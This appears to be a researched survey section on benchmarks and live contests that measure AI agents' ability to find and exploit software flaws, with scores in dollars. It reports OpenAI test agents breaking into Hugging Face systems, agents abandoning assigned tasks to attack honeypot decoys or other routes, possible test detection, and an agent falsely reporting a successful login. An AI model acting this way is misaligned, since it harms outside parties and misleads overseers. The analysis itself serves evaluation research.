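SEC-bench Pro tests an earlier stage of an attack, in which the model must find a vulnerability in a very large program and produce an input that triggers it. *SEC-bench Pro* (2026) describes 344 tasks, with 103 in V8, 104 in SpiderMonkey (Firefox's JavaScript engine) and 137 in the Linux kernel. Many of the V8 bugs had earned rewards from Google, totaling more than $1.5 million. OpenAI used the May 2026 version, which had 183 tasks and no kernel bugs.

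The benchmark's public grader runs the agent's input on the vulnerable program, on a copy with the relevant fix, and on the latest version. It then tries to determine whether the crash came from the intended part of the code, the step that had held scores down. For Astra's evaluation, OpenAI added an AI agent that reads the record of each attempt and checks whether repairing the intended source files stops the input from working. OpenAI also reported the problem to the benchmark's maintainer.

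With the corrected grading, Astra scored 85.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol 79.1%. That gap is only about 1.6 standard errors, assuming independent samples. Neowin reports June scores of 63.1% for GPT-5.5 and 69.8% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which presumably came from the faulty grader. Some of the apparent progress over the summer may therefore be due to better grading.

Lee and Brumley argue against AI judges because such judges can be biased or inaccurate. Their description of ExploitGym as relying on one is only partly true, since a program checks the flag before the judge reviews the attack. The judge can reject an attack that reached the flag but can't approve one that didn't. This combination seems better than either method alone. Fixed checks make it hard to fake code execution, but they let Astra's substitute bug through on ExploitBench and couldn't reliably identify the cause of a crash on SEC-bench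 Pro.

### Agents that attacked outside systems

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) names ExploitGym as the evaluation the agents were running. Astra was not involved. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its systems.

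ExploitGym requires agents to attack a target, and some of its tasks may have no legitimate solution. Wang, Schiller and colleagues had already seen agents give up on the assigned bug and look for another way in, though they stayed within the test environment. The July incident also shows that a realistic exploit test can be dangerous to run, because an agent skilled enough to do well may also be able to break out of that environment.

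The later version of ExploitGym, which OpenAI used for Astra, keeps the environment offline and doesn't let agents install software during a run. These restrictions make it harder for agents to cheat or escape the environment. They also make scores from the two versions harder to compare, because an agent with internet access might look up published work on a bug or download a useful tool.

OpenAI also used the hardest ExploitGym tasks to test whether a model stays within its limits. Each test includes a honeypot, a decoy system that the model could attack instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products, attacked the decoy in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. In a slightly updated version, Sol attacked the decoy in 59.6% of tests and solved the assigned task in 0.3%, while Astra never attacked the decoy and solved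 the task in 1.3%.

OpenAI cautions that finding no failures in such tests doesn't show that a model will be reliable elsewhere. Astra may sometimes detect that it is being tested, and a model that detects a decoy could avoid it for that reason, which wouldn't apply to a real system.

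## Bug-bounty tasks and scores in dollars

In the tests described so far, every task counts the same, so exploiting a bug in a little-used image converter scores as much as exploiting one in Chrome. Since 2025, several groups have instead weighted their tasks by money, using either what organisations paid for reports of real flaws or the amount an attacker could steal.

A bug bounty is a reward that an organisation pays to outsiders who find and report security flaws in its systems. The finder sends a report with a title, details of the flaw and steps to reproduce it. Staff then check the report and pay if they accept it. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes this checking as slow and largely manual, because many reports are unclear or incomplete, and it can take weeks or months of messages. Some programmes also pay for the repair. The Internet Bug Bounty, which covers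 open-source software, gives 80% of each award to the finder and 20% to the project that fixes the flaw.

Scoring by bounty value has some advantages over counting captured flags. A paid bounty shows that the software's owner accepted the flaw as real and worth fixing, whereas a CTF puzzle has no use outside a contest. Programmes usually pay more for flaws that could do more harm, and they may have to offer more where few people have the skill to find flaws. A dollar total is also easier to explain to a minister or a company board than a pass rate.

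Bounties also depend on who pays them. Google's awards for the V8 bugs in SEC-bench Pro averaged at least $14,500, while some awards in BountyBench were as low as $40. Part of that gap must come from Google's budget and the number of people who use Chrome. A volunteer project might pay little or nothing for a flaw that was just as hard to find.

### BountyBench's three tasks

BountyBench, which has the same lead author as Cybench, contains 25 open-source systems, from a Python library with 35 files to the web framework Django, which has about 6,900. Zhang and colleagues set up the servers and databases that each system needs, reproduced 40 flaws that had earned bounties, and wrote any attacks and repairs that did not already exist. The work took up to tens of hours per task. The awards range from $10 for a repair to $30,485 for a report.

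Each bounty has three tasks, 120 in total. In Detect, the agent gets the source code and access to the running system, and has to find a flaw and write a script that exploits it. In Exploit, it also gets the bounty report and has to reproduce the attack it describes. In Patch, it has to repair the code so that the researchers' attack fails and the system still passes its tests.

Detect is the hardest task to grade because the agent may attack any flaw, so the grader can't check for one particular effect. Like CyberGym's grader, it compares vulnerable and patched software, but it uses several patched copies, each with a different known flaw repaired. If the agent's script fails on only one of these copies, the agent almost certainly used the flaw repaired in that copy. The grader also accepts an attack that does obvious damage, such as taking the server offline.

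One of the systems is Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where any user could delete another organisation's projects because the code didn't check who owned them. In a successful run, the agent's script logged in as one user and deleted another user's project. The same script failed on a copy of Lunary with an ownership check.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can detect only the flaws they added to the benchmark and attacks that do obvious damage. An agent that found a new, subtle flaw in Django would probably score zero, although a real bug-bounty programme might pay for it.

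Zhang and colleagues vary the difficulty by changing how much they tell the agent about the flaw. In the standard Detect task, the agent gets no hint. The next step gives it the flaw's category from a public catalogue of weaknesses, such as "authorization bypass", and the one after that adds the title of the bounty report. The last step gives it the whole report, which is the Exploit task. As agents improve, evaluators can compare them at the steps with less information.

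### Success rates and dollar totals

The NeurIPS version of *BountyBench* covers ten agents. The table lists the eight agents from the earlier full paper, each allowed up to three attempts per task. "Custom" means a simple harness based on Cybench's, while Codex CLI and Claude Code are commercial coding agents.

| Agent | Flaws detected, of 40 | Detect awards | Detect cost | Exploit | Patch | Patch awards |
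|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex CLI, o3 | 5 | $3,720 | $123 | 47.5% | 90% | $14,152 |
| Codex CLI, o4-mini | 2 | $2,400 | $70 | 32.5% | 90% | $14,422 |
| Claude Code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $1,350 | $185 | 57.5% | 87.5% | $13,862 |
| Custom, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | $1,025 | $203 | 67.5% | 60% | $11,285 |
| Custom, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 | $1,080 | $66 | 40% | 45% | $3,832 |
| Custom, DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | $125 | $115 | 37.5% | 50% | $4,319 |
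| Custom, GPT-4.1 | 0 | $0 | $44 | 55% | 50% | $4,420 |
| Custom, o3 | 0 | $0 | $368 | 37.5% | 35% | $3,216 |

Patching success depended heavily on the harness. OpenAI's o3 patched 35% of the flaws when run in the custom harness and 90% in Codex CLI. Codex CLI has a special tool for editing files and ran without the custom harness's limits on tokens and turns. Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the custom harness wrote 34 patches that blocked the attack, but ten of them broke something else.

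Ranking agents by dollar value instead of success rate can reverse their order. In the custom harness, Claude 3.7 Sonnet detected two flaws worth a total of $1,025, while Gemini 2.5 Pro detected one worth $1,080. There were too few successes for either measure to show which model is better at finding flaws.

The largest award, $30,485, makes the problem much worse. None of the eight agents detected that flaw. An agent that found it and nothing else would have a success rate of 2.5%, half that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and would earn more than three times as much as all eight agents together. The awards for repairs are skewed too. The largest, $7,621, is more than GPT-4.1's total for 20 patches. Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned $6,865 more than GPT-4.1 with only four more patches in the same harness, most likely because it fixed the $7,621 flaw.

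An agent's dollar total can fall when the task gets easier. When the eight agents were told the category of the flaw, their combined Detect awards rose from $9,700 to $18,705, but o4-mini's total fell from $2,400 to $1,475 and Gemini's from $1,080 to $125. The hint is unlikely to have made them worse at finding flaws, since one or two different successes are enough to change a total by that much.

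The combined totals also count the same flaw several times. If each bounty paid out only once, as in a real programme, the eight agents would have earned $5,825 for detection instead of $9,700, and $14,794 for repairs instead of $69,508. Zhang and colleagues report both sets of figures but put the larger ones in the main text.

Memorisation probably explains little of the detection result, because $7,920 of the $9,700 came from flaws that became public after the model's knowledge cutoff. In one run at an easier step, Claude Code looked up the official page on a flaw whose catalogue number was in the report's title, but the standard Detect task provides no such number.

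### Simulated theft from smart contracts

Attacks on smart contracts can be scored in dollars without relying on an organisation's payment policy. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers share, and it can hold and transfer cryptocurrency without a person approving each transaction. The code and balances are public, so a tester can copy the blockchain as it stood on a particular day, run an attack on the copy and count the attacker's gain.

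In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues published SCONE-bench, developed in a research programme at Anthropic. It contains 405 smart contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. The agent gets a contract's source code and balances, one million units of the blockchain's own currency, and 60 minutes to write an attack. It succeeds if the attack increases its funds by at least 0.1 units. The researchers gave each model eight attempts per contract and converted the gain to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real theft.

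To limit contamination, they reported separate results for contracts that attackers exploited after the models' training data ended. They used March 2025 as the cut-off for most models and June 2025 for Claude Opus 4.5. In a further experiment, they tested agents on recently deployed contracts with no known flaw.

| Test | Contracts | Exploited | Simulated takings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole benchmark, ten models combined | 405 | 207 | $550.1 million |
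| After the cut-offs, Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 combined | 34 | 19 | $4.6 million |
| After June 2025, Opus 4.5 alone | 20 | 13 | $3.7 million |
| No known flaw, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | 2,849 | 2 | $3,694 |

Xiao and colleagues argue for measuring dollars rather than success rates because attackers care about how much they can take. In their example, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 both exploited a flaw in a token called FPC. GPT-5 took $1.12 million, while Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million by attacking more of the markets where the token was traded. A pass-or-fail score, such as whether a model captured a flag, would treat the two as equal and miss this difference in ability.

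The same example shows how much the total can depend on a single flaw. FPC accounts for about 95% of Opus 4.5's $3.7 million, so the model's 12 other successes were worth around $200,000 together. Across the three models, two flaws make up 92% of the $4.6 million. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a few outliers dominate the total and call it an imperfect measure.

They nevertheless infer from it that agents' takings on the 2025 contracts doubled every 1.3 months over a year. By their account, the share of contracts after the cut-off that agents exploited rose from 2% to 56%, and the takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million. Leaving out the two most valuable flaws gives a doubling time of nearly two months, assuming the original $5,000 came from neither. That is still very fast growth, but the exact rate depends on two contracts that happened to hold a lot of money.

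Xiao and colleagues also found no meaningful correlation between any of their measures of a flaw's complexity and the money taken by exploiting it, which depended mainly on how much the contract held at the time. One of the new flaws that their agents found was worth about $2,500 in October 2025 but would have been worth nearly $19,000 in June, though the code was no easier to attack then. Dollar scores are therefore a reasonable measure of potential loss on smart contracts but a very poor measure of difficulty.

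Their claim that agents could have carried out more than half of the blockchain exploits of 2025 also needs qualifying. They excluded thefts that relied on stolen keys or deceiving people. The agents also knew which contract to attack, while the original thieves had to find it among very many others.

### EVMbench and the dispute over its results

OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) presented a second smart-contract benchmark, built with the investment firm Paradigm. It draws on 40 audits, mostly from Code4rena, a platform where auditors compete to find flaws before a contract goes into use. In the Detect task, the agent looks for the flaws that the auditors reported, and the score includes the rewards attached to them. In Patch, it repairs the contract, and in Exploit, it tries to drain the contract's funds on a local test blockchain.

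EVMbench launched in February 2026 with 120 flaws for Detect, 45 for Patch and 24 for Exploit, according to Cantina's *EVMbench is a line in the sand for onchain security*. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Detect score, 45.6%. GPT-5.3-Codex had the best scores on Patch, 41.5%, and Exploit, 72.2%. OpenAI's announcement now lists 117 flaws and Exploit scores of 71.0% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 33.3% for GPT-5, without explaining the change. The new scores are consistent with an average of three runs on 23 Exploit tasks instead of 24.

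In Detect, too, the gap between models depends on whether it is measured in dollars or in flaws found. *OpenAI pits AI agents against each other to red team smart contracts*, a news summary, reports average awards of $37,824 for Opus 4.6 and $25,112 for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini's Detect score was only 16.7%. If the summary is accurate, Gemini found little more than a third as many flaws as Opus but earned two-thirds as much.

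OpenAI blocked internet access during the EVMbench test, but the models may have read the audit reports in training, since about 36 of the 40 audits date from before August 2025. The security firm OpenZeppelin (2026) therefore reviewed some of the newer material and concluded that at least four flaws rated "high severity" could not be exploited. In two cases, the supposed attack relied on arithmetic overflowing silently, which the contract's version of its programming language prevents. An agent that correctly ignored these flaws would lose marks in Detect.

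Four flaws out of 120 would lower the highest possible score by only about 3 points. The error rate in the rest of the set is unknown, and these four are weak evidence of it because they all come from contracts for Tempo, a payments blockchain, rather than from the public contests.

Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026), in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, tested whether the results carried over to new attacks. They collected 22 real thefts that took place after mid-February 2026, by which time nearly all the tested models were already public. The best agent detected 65% of the flaws. But when five agents tried to carry out the thefts on copies of the real blockchains, none succeeded in any of the 110 agent-incident pairs.

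The result of 0 out of 110 is very hard to reconcile with Opus 4.5's 13 successes out of 20 on SCONE-bench, since even the upper end of its 95% Wilson interval is only 3.4%. Weaker models probably don't explain the gap, because all the models Peng and colleagues used date from September 2025 or later. The set-up probably matters more. SCONE-bench gives agents eight attempts, the contract's balances, a very large starting fund and a tool that finds the best way to trade one token for another. Peng and colleagues made agents look up the state of the blockchain and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Some contamination may also remain in SCONE-bench, as Xiao and colleagues concede, because thefts from smart contracts are public. Running the same agents on both sets under the same rules would show how much each factor contributes.

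Peng and colleagues conclude that their result contradicts EVMbench's finding that discovering flaws is the main bottleneck, but the two results may describe different conditions. When EVMbench gave agents hints, one agent's Exploit score rose from 65.2% to 95.7% (consistent with 15 and 22 of 23 tasks). An agent that knows the flaw can nearly always exploit it on a clean test blockchain with everything in place. The agents failed on a copy of the real blockchain, where they also had to arrange the money and the trades.

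Peng and colleagues also found that model rankings changed with the harness and the dataset. An open-source harness beat the developers' own in five of six comparisons, by up to 5 points. GPT-5.2 scored 8 points higher on Exploit at low reasoning effort than at its highest setting, but the gap is only about two tasks and could be chance. Two of the three authors work at or interned with BlockSec, a company that audits smart contracts, and OpenZeppelin also sells audits. Both companies have a commercial interest in showing that agents can't replace auditors.

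### Costs that the totals leave out

An attacker might have made less than the $4.6 million taken in simulation, because someone else could exploit a contract first, the owner could notice and freeze it, and the attacker has to pay for every failed attempt. A benchmark made up only of vulnerable targets leaves out most of the cost of failed attempts. Xiao and colleagues say that, for this reason, their main results can't show profit.

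Their experiment on 2,849 contracts comes closer. They started with 9.4 million contracts and kept those with public source code, recent trades and at least $1,000 available for trading. Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476, or $1.22 per run. GPT-5 found two flaws worth a total of $3,694 in the simulation, for a profit of $218, or $109 per flaw, before labor costs.

An anonymous volunteer rescued the money at risk from the first flaw, and a real attacker took about $1,000 through the second four days after the agent had found it. Xiao and colleagues argue that their costs are an upper bound, because attackers could choose targets more carefully and newer models need fewer tokens. The number of tokens needed for a successful exploit fell by about two-thirds from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, in under six months.

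Zhang and colleagues subtract running costs for BountyBench as well. Codex CLI with o3 still nets $3,597 on Detect, DeepSeek-R1 nets about $10, and o3 in the custom harness loses $368. But every system in the benchmark has a flaw that once earned a bounty, and real bounty hunters spend much of their time on software where they find nothing.

BountyBench also suggests that agents could detect more vulnerabilities by trying the categories in the weakness catalogue, which has fewer than 1,000. For Codex CLI with o3, one pass over the 40 tasks with the right category supplied cost $98 and earned $6,630. Trying 1,000 categories at that rate would cost about $98,000, so the idea makes financial sense only if the agent sticks to the most likely ones. Trying the 27 categories that occur in BountyBench would cost about $2,600.

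False reports add a cost that falls on other people. For a bounty programme and its hunters together,

net value = value of the real reports − cost of all runs − (false reports × cost of checking one)

Suppose an agent scans 1,000 pieces of software at $4 each, finds five flaws worth $1,000 each and files 200 false reports. Its operator earns $5,000 and spends $4,000, for a profit of $1,000. If rejecting each false report takes $50 of someone's time, the bug-bounty programmes lose $10,000, and the overall result is a loss of $9,000. The operator has no reason to stop because it still makes a profit. This matters because agents now submit reports to real programmes.

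None of the three benchmarks penalizes false reports. This matters less in BountyBench and SCONE-bench, which require a working attack that a program can easily check. EVMbench's Detect accepts a written report. When an agent lists issues that the human auditors did not, OpenAI says it cannot reliably tell whether those issues are real. An agent can therefore raise its score by reporting everything that looks suspicious. Peng and colleagues note that their own re-test has the same weakness.

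Zhang and colleagues also concede that bounties don't measure the harm from an attack. A bounty is what a defender pays to learn about a flaw, and the damage from an attack can be far greater. In November 2025, for example, a thief took more than $120 million from Balancer, a cryptocurrency exchange that runs on smart contracts, by exploiting the way it rounded numbers.

### How much room is left

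Scores on BountyBench's Patch task were close to the ceiling from the start. The best agent earned 97% of the total value of the bounties that at least one of the eight agents patched, and the two Codex agents each fixed 36 of the 40 flaws. Exploit left more room for improvement, with a best score of 67.5%, and Detect left far more, with a best score of 12.5%. There seem to be no published BountyBench results for the leading models of 2026. They would probably do much better on Exploit, given how far CyberGym scores rose over the same period, but those scores are weaker evidence about Detect, where the agent gets no description of the flaw.

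EVMbench's Exploit mode also looks likely to saturate soon. The experiment with hints shows that at least 22 of the 23 tasks are solvable, and GPT-5.3-Codex was already solving about 16 on average in February 2026. Detect mode was much further from saturation, with a best score of 47.5% in the re-test by Peng and colleagues, but nobody has established how many of the flaws it includes are genuine.

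On SCONE-bench, the dollar score could reach its ceiling long before the success rate does. An agent that exploited only two of the 34 newer contracts, and matched the best known takings on both, would fail 94% of the tasks but collect 92% of the money the three leading models took between them. Its total would be close to that of an agent that solved all 19 of the contracts exploited so far.

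## AI agents in live bug-bounty programmes and human competitions

People had already been paid for finding the flaws in BountyBench before any agent attacked them. Live events, such as the contests CTFusion used, have no published solutions yet, and nobody has a full list of the flaws in a real network or website. Contests also include human opponents, so researchers can compare an agent's result directly with human results on the same tasks.

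Live events also give evaluators much less control. They are hard to repeat, and entrants decide how many people, how much computing power and how many hours to use. An agent's owner can stop it early or enter it only in events that suit it. These choices affected most of the live results from 2025.

### Palisade's two contests in March 2025

Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, helped run two contests in which AI agents competed alongside human teams. Petrov and Volkov (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that they invited outside teams because a single evaluator's harness often understates what a model can do.

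The first contest, AI vs. Humans, lasted 48 hours and had 20 challenges from Hack The Box, all cryptography or reverse-engineering tasks that an agent could solve on its own computer. Petrov and Volkov set the difficulty so that their older agent, React&Plan, would solve about half. React&Plan solved 14, and four of the seven AI agents solved 19. Of the 158 teams that solved at least one challenge, 152 were human. The best AI agent came 20th, in the top 5% of the 403 registered teams but the top 13% of those that solved at least one challenge.

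The contest was too easy to rank the best entrants by skill. Ties were broken by speed, and an agent that solved 18 challenges came 34th, so the 33 entries above it must have solved at least 18. One of the four leading agents took its developer 17 hours to build, while another, CAI, took about 500. Both got the same score, so the results don't show whether the extra work helped.

Cyber Apocalypse, held a week later, was much further from saturation. It had 8,129 human teams and 62 challenges of many kinds. CAI solved 20 and came 859th, roughly in the top tenth of registered teams and the top fifth of those that solved at least one challenge. Palisade's own three agents solved five, three and two. Their harness was not designed to interact with external machines, which about two-thirds of the challenges required.

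CAI's final rank is misleading because its developers switched it off after three hours, while the human teams could keep playing for several days. *CAI* (2025) reports that the agent was 22nd when it was switched off, with 30 of the 77 flags captured. That rank is probably too flattering, since many teams would have barely started.

Petrov and Volkov also used Cyber Apocalypse to estimate a time horizon. They measured the median time human participants took from first opening a challenge to submitting the flag. Agents had a 50% chance of solving challenges that took people about an hour. The estimate stayed in the same range when they changed which human teams counted as experts.

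The one-hour estimate is rough. Solve times include time a player spends sleeping or working on something else, which makes tasks look longer. People who never find the flag have no solve time, which makes hard tasks look shorter. CAI's early stop may also have lowered the estimate, if Petrov and Volkov counted challenges it never reached as failures.

### CAI's 2025 record

CAI's developers work at Alias Robotics, which sells the system. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) report its results at five events and argue that well-built agents have now solved jeopardy contests.

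| Event | Teams | Best rank during the event | Final rank | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vs. Humans | 163 | 6 | 21 | 19 of 20 flags |
| Cyber Apocalypse | 8,129 | 22 | 859 | 30 of 77 flags |
| Dragos OT (industrial systems) | over 1,200 | 1 | 6 | 32 of 34 challenges |
| UWSP Pointer Overflow | 635 | 14 | 21 | 58 solves |
| Neurogrid | 155 | 1 | 1 | 41 of 45 flags |

CAI finished first only at Neurogrid, where all 155 teams were AI teams, so that win doesn't show how it compares with people. By Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' description of the event, CAI took 64 minutes to reach a score that another AI team needed more than 24 hours to reach. They nevertheless use this result to claim a twentyfold speed advantage over human teams.

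They also say that AI teams solved 95% of the challenges at AI vs. Humans and that the top human teams solved 71%. The 71% figure can't be right if it refers to the best human teams, because every team that finished above CAI was human and solved at least 19 of the 20 challenges.

The Dragos contest is better evidence, since CAI led a large field of human teams after seven hours. It reached 10,000 points first, about ten minutes before the fastest human team. The paper's figure of 37% faster is relative to the average of the top five human teams, one of which took more than 20 hours to reach that score. CAI's advantage is 18% if that team is excluded, and 3% over the fastest human team.

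Five human teams overtook CAI after its developers paused it at 24 hours. The pause may have made little difference, because CAI had scored nothing for more than three hours and had failed at the remaining challenges.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge that the last 5% or so of challenges resist automation, often because a solution needs cultural knowledge or has hidden steps. They warn that researchers may have built agents that are good at capturing flags but lack broader security skills, and that contest wins don't guarantee success on real systems. They recommend keeping jeopardy contests as regression tests and moving to attack-defence contests, where opponents adapt.

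### Human teams that use AI

By 2026, human teams' results in a contest were no longer a measure of unaided human skill, because teams were using AI. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026), by researchers at William & Mary and IBM, followed teams that used AI during a live contest and tested four autonomous agents on the same new challenges. The teams gave the AI larger parts of the work as the contest went on. Often their main difficulty was that they gave it poor instructions or left out necessary context. The autonomous agents, which wrote their own prompts, outperformed most of the teams and placed second overall.

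That result is stronger than second place against unaided players would have been. It also suggests that human help doesn't always improve an AI agent's performance, although two years earlier human guidance tripled GPT-4o's score on AutoPenBench.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

The AI Cyber Challenge was a two-year contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which AI systems had to find and repair software flaws. The seven finalists ran without human help for about 143 hours in August 2025. Each had $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit, so budgets were much better controlled than in an ordinary contest.

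The organisers planted 63 flaws, most of them newly written to avoid contamination, in real open-source C and Java programs. A system earned 1 or 2 points for an input that triggered a flaw and 3 to 6 for a working repair. It also earned points for judging whether security alerts were genuine, and gained or lost up to 7 for grouping its findings by flaw. Early answers earned more, and systems with many wrong answers lost part of their score.

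Together, the finalists found 54 of the planted flaws (86%) and repaired 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found 37%. The two rounds had different tasks, rules and budgets, so the rise doesn't reflect technical progress alone. The finalists also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They produced 11 repairs for flaws of this kind, all in Java programs.

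The teams in DARPA's AIxCC competition spent $359,000 in total, or about $5,000 for each distinct flaw they found, planted or real. DARPA instead compared bug bounties, which can run to hundreds of thousands of dollars, with an average cost of $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any successful submission as a task, including a correct verdict on a security alert. The cost per flaw is the better figure to compare with a bounty, even though it includes the cost of several teams finding the same flaw.

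The final scores depended heavily on reliability. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, studied the seven systems and the competition's records. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, followed by Trail of Bits with 219.4 and Theori with 210.7. Both runners-up stopped scoring partway through, most likely because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Theori would have finished second without its penalties for wrong answers.

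Zhang, Park and colleagues then tested how hard the tasks were. Under ideal conditions, ordinary fuzzing without a language model found 34 of the 63 planted flaws, and a simple AI repair agent fixed 31. They conclude that a system that applied such methods reliably would have finished in the top three. Language models did help, as six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed. Several of the researchers work at Georgia Tech, which was part of the winning team, Team Atlanta, but their findings suggest that the team's lead was less of a technical advantage than it seemed.

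### XBOW on HackerOne

In June 2025, XBOW's agent reached first place on the US leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform that runs bug-bounty programmes for companies. HackerOne's co-founder Michiel Prins told The Star (*One of the best hackers in the US is an AI bot*, 2025) that the ranking reflects how many flaws a hacker has found and how important each one is. A hacker can therefore reach the top by finding a few serious flaws or many lesser ones.

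XBOW took the second route. In CyberScoop's *Is XBOW's success the beginning of the end of human-led bug hunting?*, HackerOne's Prins said that XBOW's average impact score was around 17 on a scale from 1 to 50, and that this reflected a focus on flaws of low to medium severity. HackerOne has a commercial interest in saying that companies still need human hackers, but XBOW's own figures are fairly close to his description. In 90 days, its reports received 54 critical ratings, 242 high, 524 medium and 65 low, so two-thirds were medium or low.

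Those ratings also include reports that were not accepted as new flaws. XBOW's *The Road to Top 1* gives the status of nearly all the company's roughly 1,060 submissions.

| Status | Reports |
|---|---|
| Resolved | 130 |
| Acknowledged but not resolved | 303 |
| New or awaiting review | 158 |
| Duplicate of an earlier report | 208 |
| Informative (usually no action needed) | 209 |
| Not applicable | 36 |

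Only 591 reports were accepted or still undecided, but 885 had a severity rating, so at least 294 of the rated reports must have been duplicates, informative or not applicable. XBOW also says that programme owners confirmed every submission as a real, actionable problem, but its own table shows that programmes had accepted only 433 of the 886 reports with a decision, or 49%. Adding the duplicates, which usually describe a real flaw that someone else reported first, raises the share to 72%.

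People were involved before and after the agent's testing, although XBOW describes the agent as needing no human input. They helped to interpret each programme's rules, and the company built a separate system to pick promising targets from hundreds of thousands. Its security team reviewed every report before submission, as HackerOne requires for automated tools. XBOW's founder, Oege de Moor, told CyberScoop that the false-positive rate was between 0% and 10%, depending on the type of flaw. Because people removed mistakes before HackerOne saw them, the leaderboard is weak evidence of the agent's own accuracy.

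The ranking didn't account for spending either. De Moor said the agent cost more to run than it earned in bounties. HackerOne soon separated companies and other groups from individuals on its leaderboards. Its report *Hacking in the Age of AI* says that bots do best on flaws with predictable behaviour, while individual researchers still find most of the serious flaws.

### ARTEMIS and ten professionals

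*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones et al., 2025) provided a better comparison with human experts. It tested ten professionals, six existing agents and the researchers' own harness, ARTEMIS, on a university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Each professional received $2,000 and worked for up to ten hours. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten counted. In ARTEMIS, a supervisor model starts other agents to investigate promising machines and has a separate module check their findings.

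Each valid finding earned points for technical difficulty and for severity, with severity points ranging from 1 for an informational finding to 8 for a critical flaw. Participants scored more for exploiting a flaw than for only confirming it. The formula did not deduct points for false reports.

| Participant | Valid findings / submitted | Score | Running cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 / 13 | 111.4 | – |
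| ARTEMIS, several models | 9 / 11 | 95.2 | $59 |
| Second-best professional | 8 / 8 | 90.0 | – |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 / 11 | 53.2 | $18 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 4 / 7 | 38.6 | not given |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 4 / 5 | 19.4 | not given |

The stronger version of ARTEMIS came second overall. It also came second on severity points alone and third on difficulty points alone, so its rank doesn't depend much on how the researchers combined the two. But they ran each version only once, and they acknowledge that the samples are too small for statistical tests.

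The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 rate for a professional. The abstract mentions the second place alongside a cost of $18 an hour, but that was the cost of a different version, which came seventh. Neither version's figure includes the researcher who watched each agent throughout and could stop it, or the time needed to check false reports.

ARTEMIS reported false findings more often than the professionals. Across its two runs, 15 of 22 findings were valid (68%), compared with 69 of 71 for the ten professionals (97%). In one case it reported that it had logged in with a default password when the site had only sent it back to the login page, which a person looking at a browser would have noticed at once.

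ARTEMIS also struggled with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a remote-control tool with a web interface, but ARTEMIS reported minor problems with the same tool and moved on. But working from the command line helped it break into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not load its page.

When Lin and colleagues gave the GPT-5 version hints about four flaws it had missed, it found each one at least once. This suggests that it had more trouble noticing where to look than carrying out an attack. Deng and colleagues found much the same on single machines.

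The ARTEMIS and CyAgent harnesses differed much more on the live network than on Cybench. With GPT-5, ARTEMIS solved 48.6% of Cybench and CyAgent 45.9%, a gap of about one task. On the network, ARTEMIS scored nearly three times as high as CyAgent. CyAgent stopped in under two hours, while ARTEMIS kept working and kept track of what it had found, which matters much less on a short puzzle. Each ran only once, so noise could explain some of the gap on the network, but probably not most of it.

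The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved some suspicious actions that they would otherwise have blocked, so the test did not include a normal defence.

### What AI reports did to bounty programmes

Maintainers have to check every report, even if a leaderboard doesn't count it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, received large numbers of worthless AI-written reports in 2025, which he calls slop. According to LWN, he first asked people to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of January 2026.

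When curl returned to HackerOne in March, it received about twice as many reports as in 2025, but the worthless ones had largely disappeared. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), Stenberg says that 15% to 16% of reports described confirmed vulnerabilities, at least as high a share as in 2024. According to Elektroniktidningen's *New problem*, he credits better tools. Maintainers of glibc, Vim and Node.js described a similar increase in valid reports. Better AI may not be the whole explanation, because the end of curl's bounty may have discouraged people who were filing careless reports for money.

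The workload did not fall as reports improved. By late May, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate, according to Stenberg's account in Willison (2026). If the confirmation rate stayed the same, about one report a week described a real vulnerability, and maintainers had to investigate about six others. These reports are long and detailed, so the wrong ones probably take longer to reject than slop did.

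The Internet Bug Bounty stopped accepting new submissions in spring 2026. HackerOne said that AI had sped up discovery and upset the balance between finding flaws and fixing them (Slashdot, *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research*). Node.js lost its bounty funding as a result and suspended its own rewards (Node.js, *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*).

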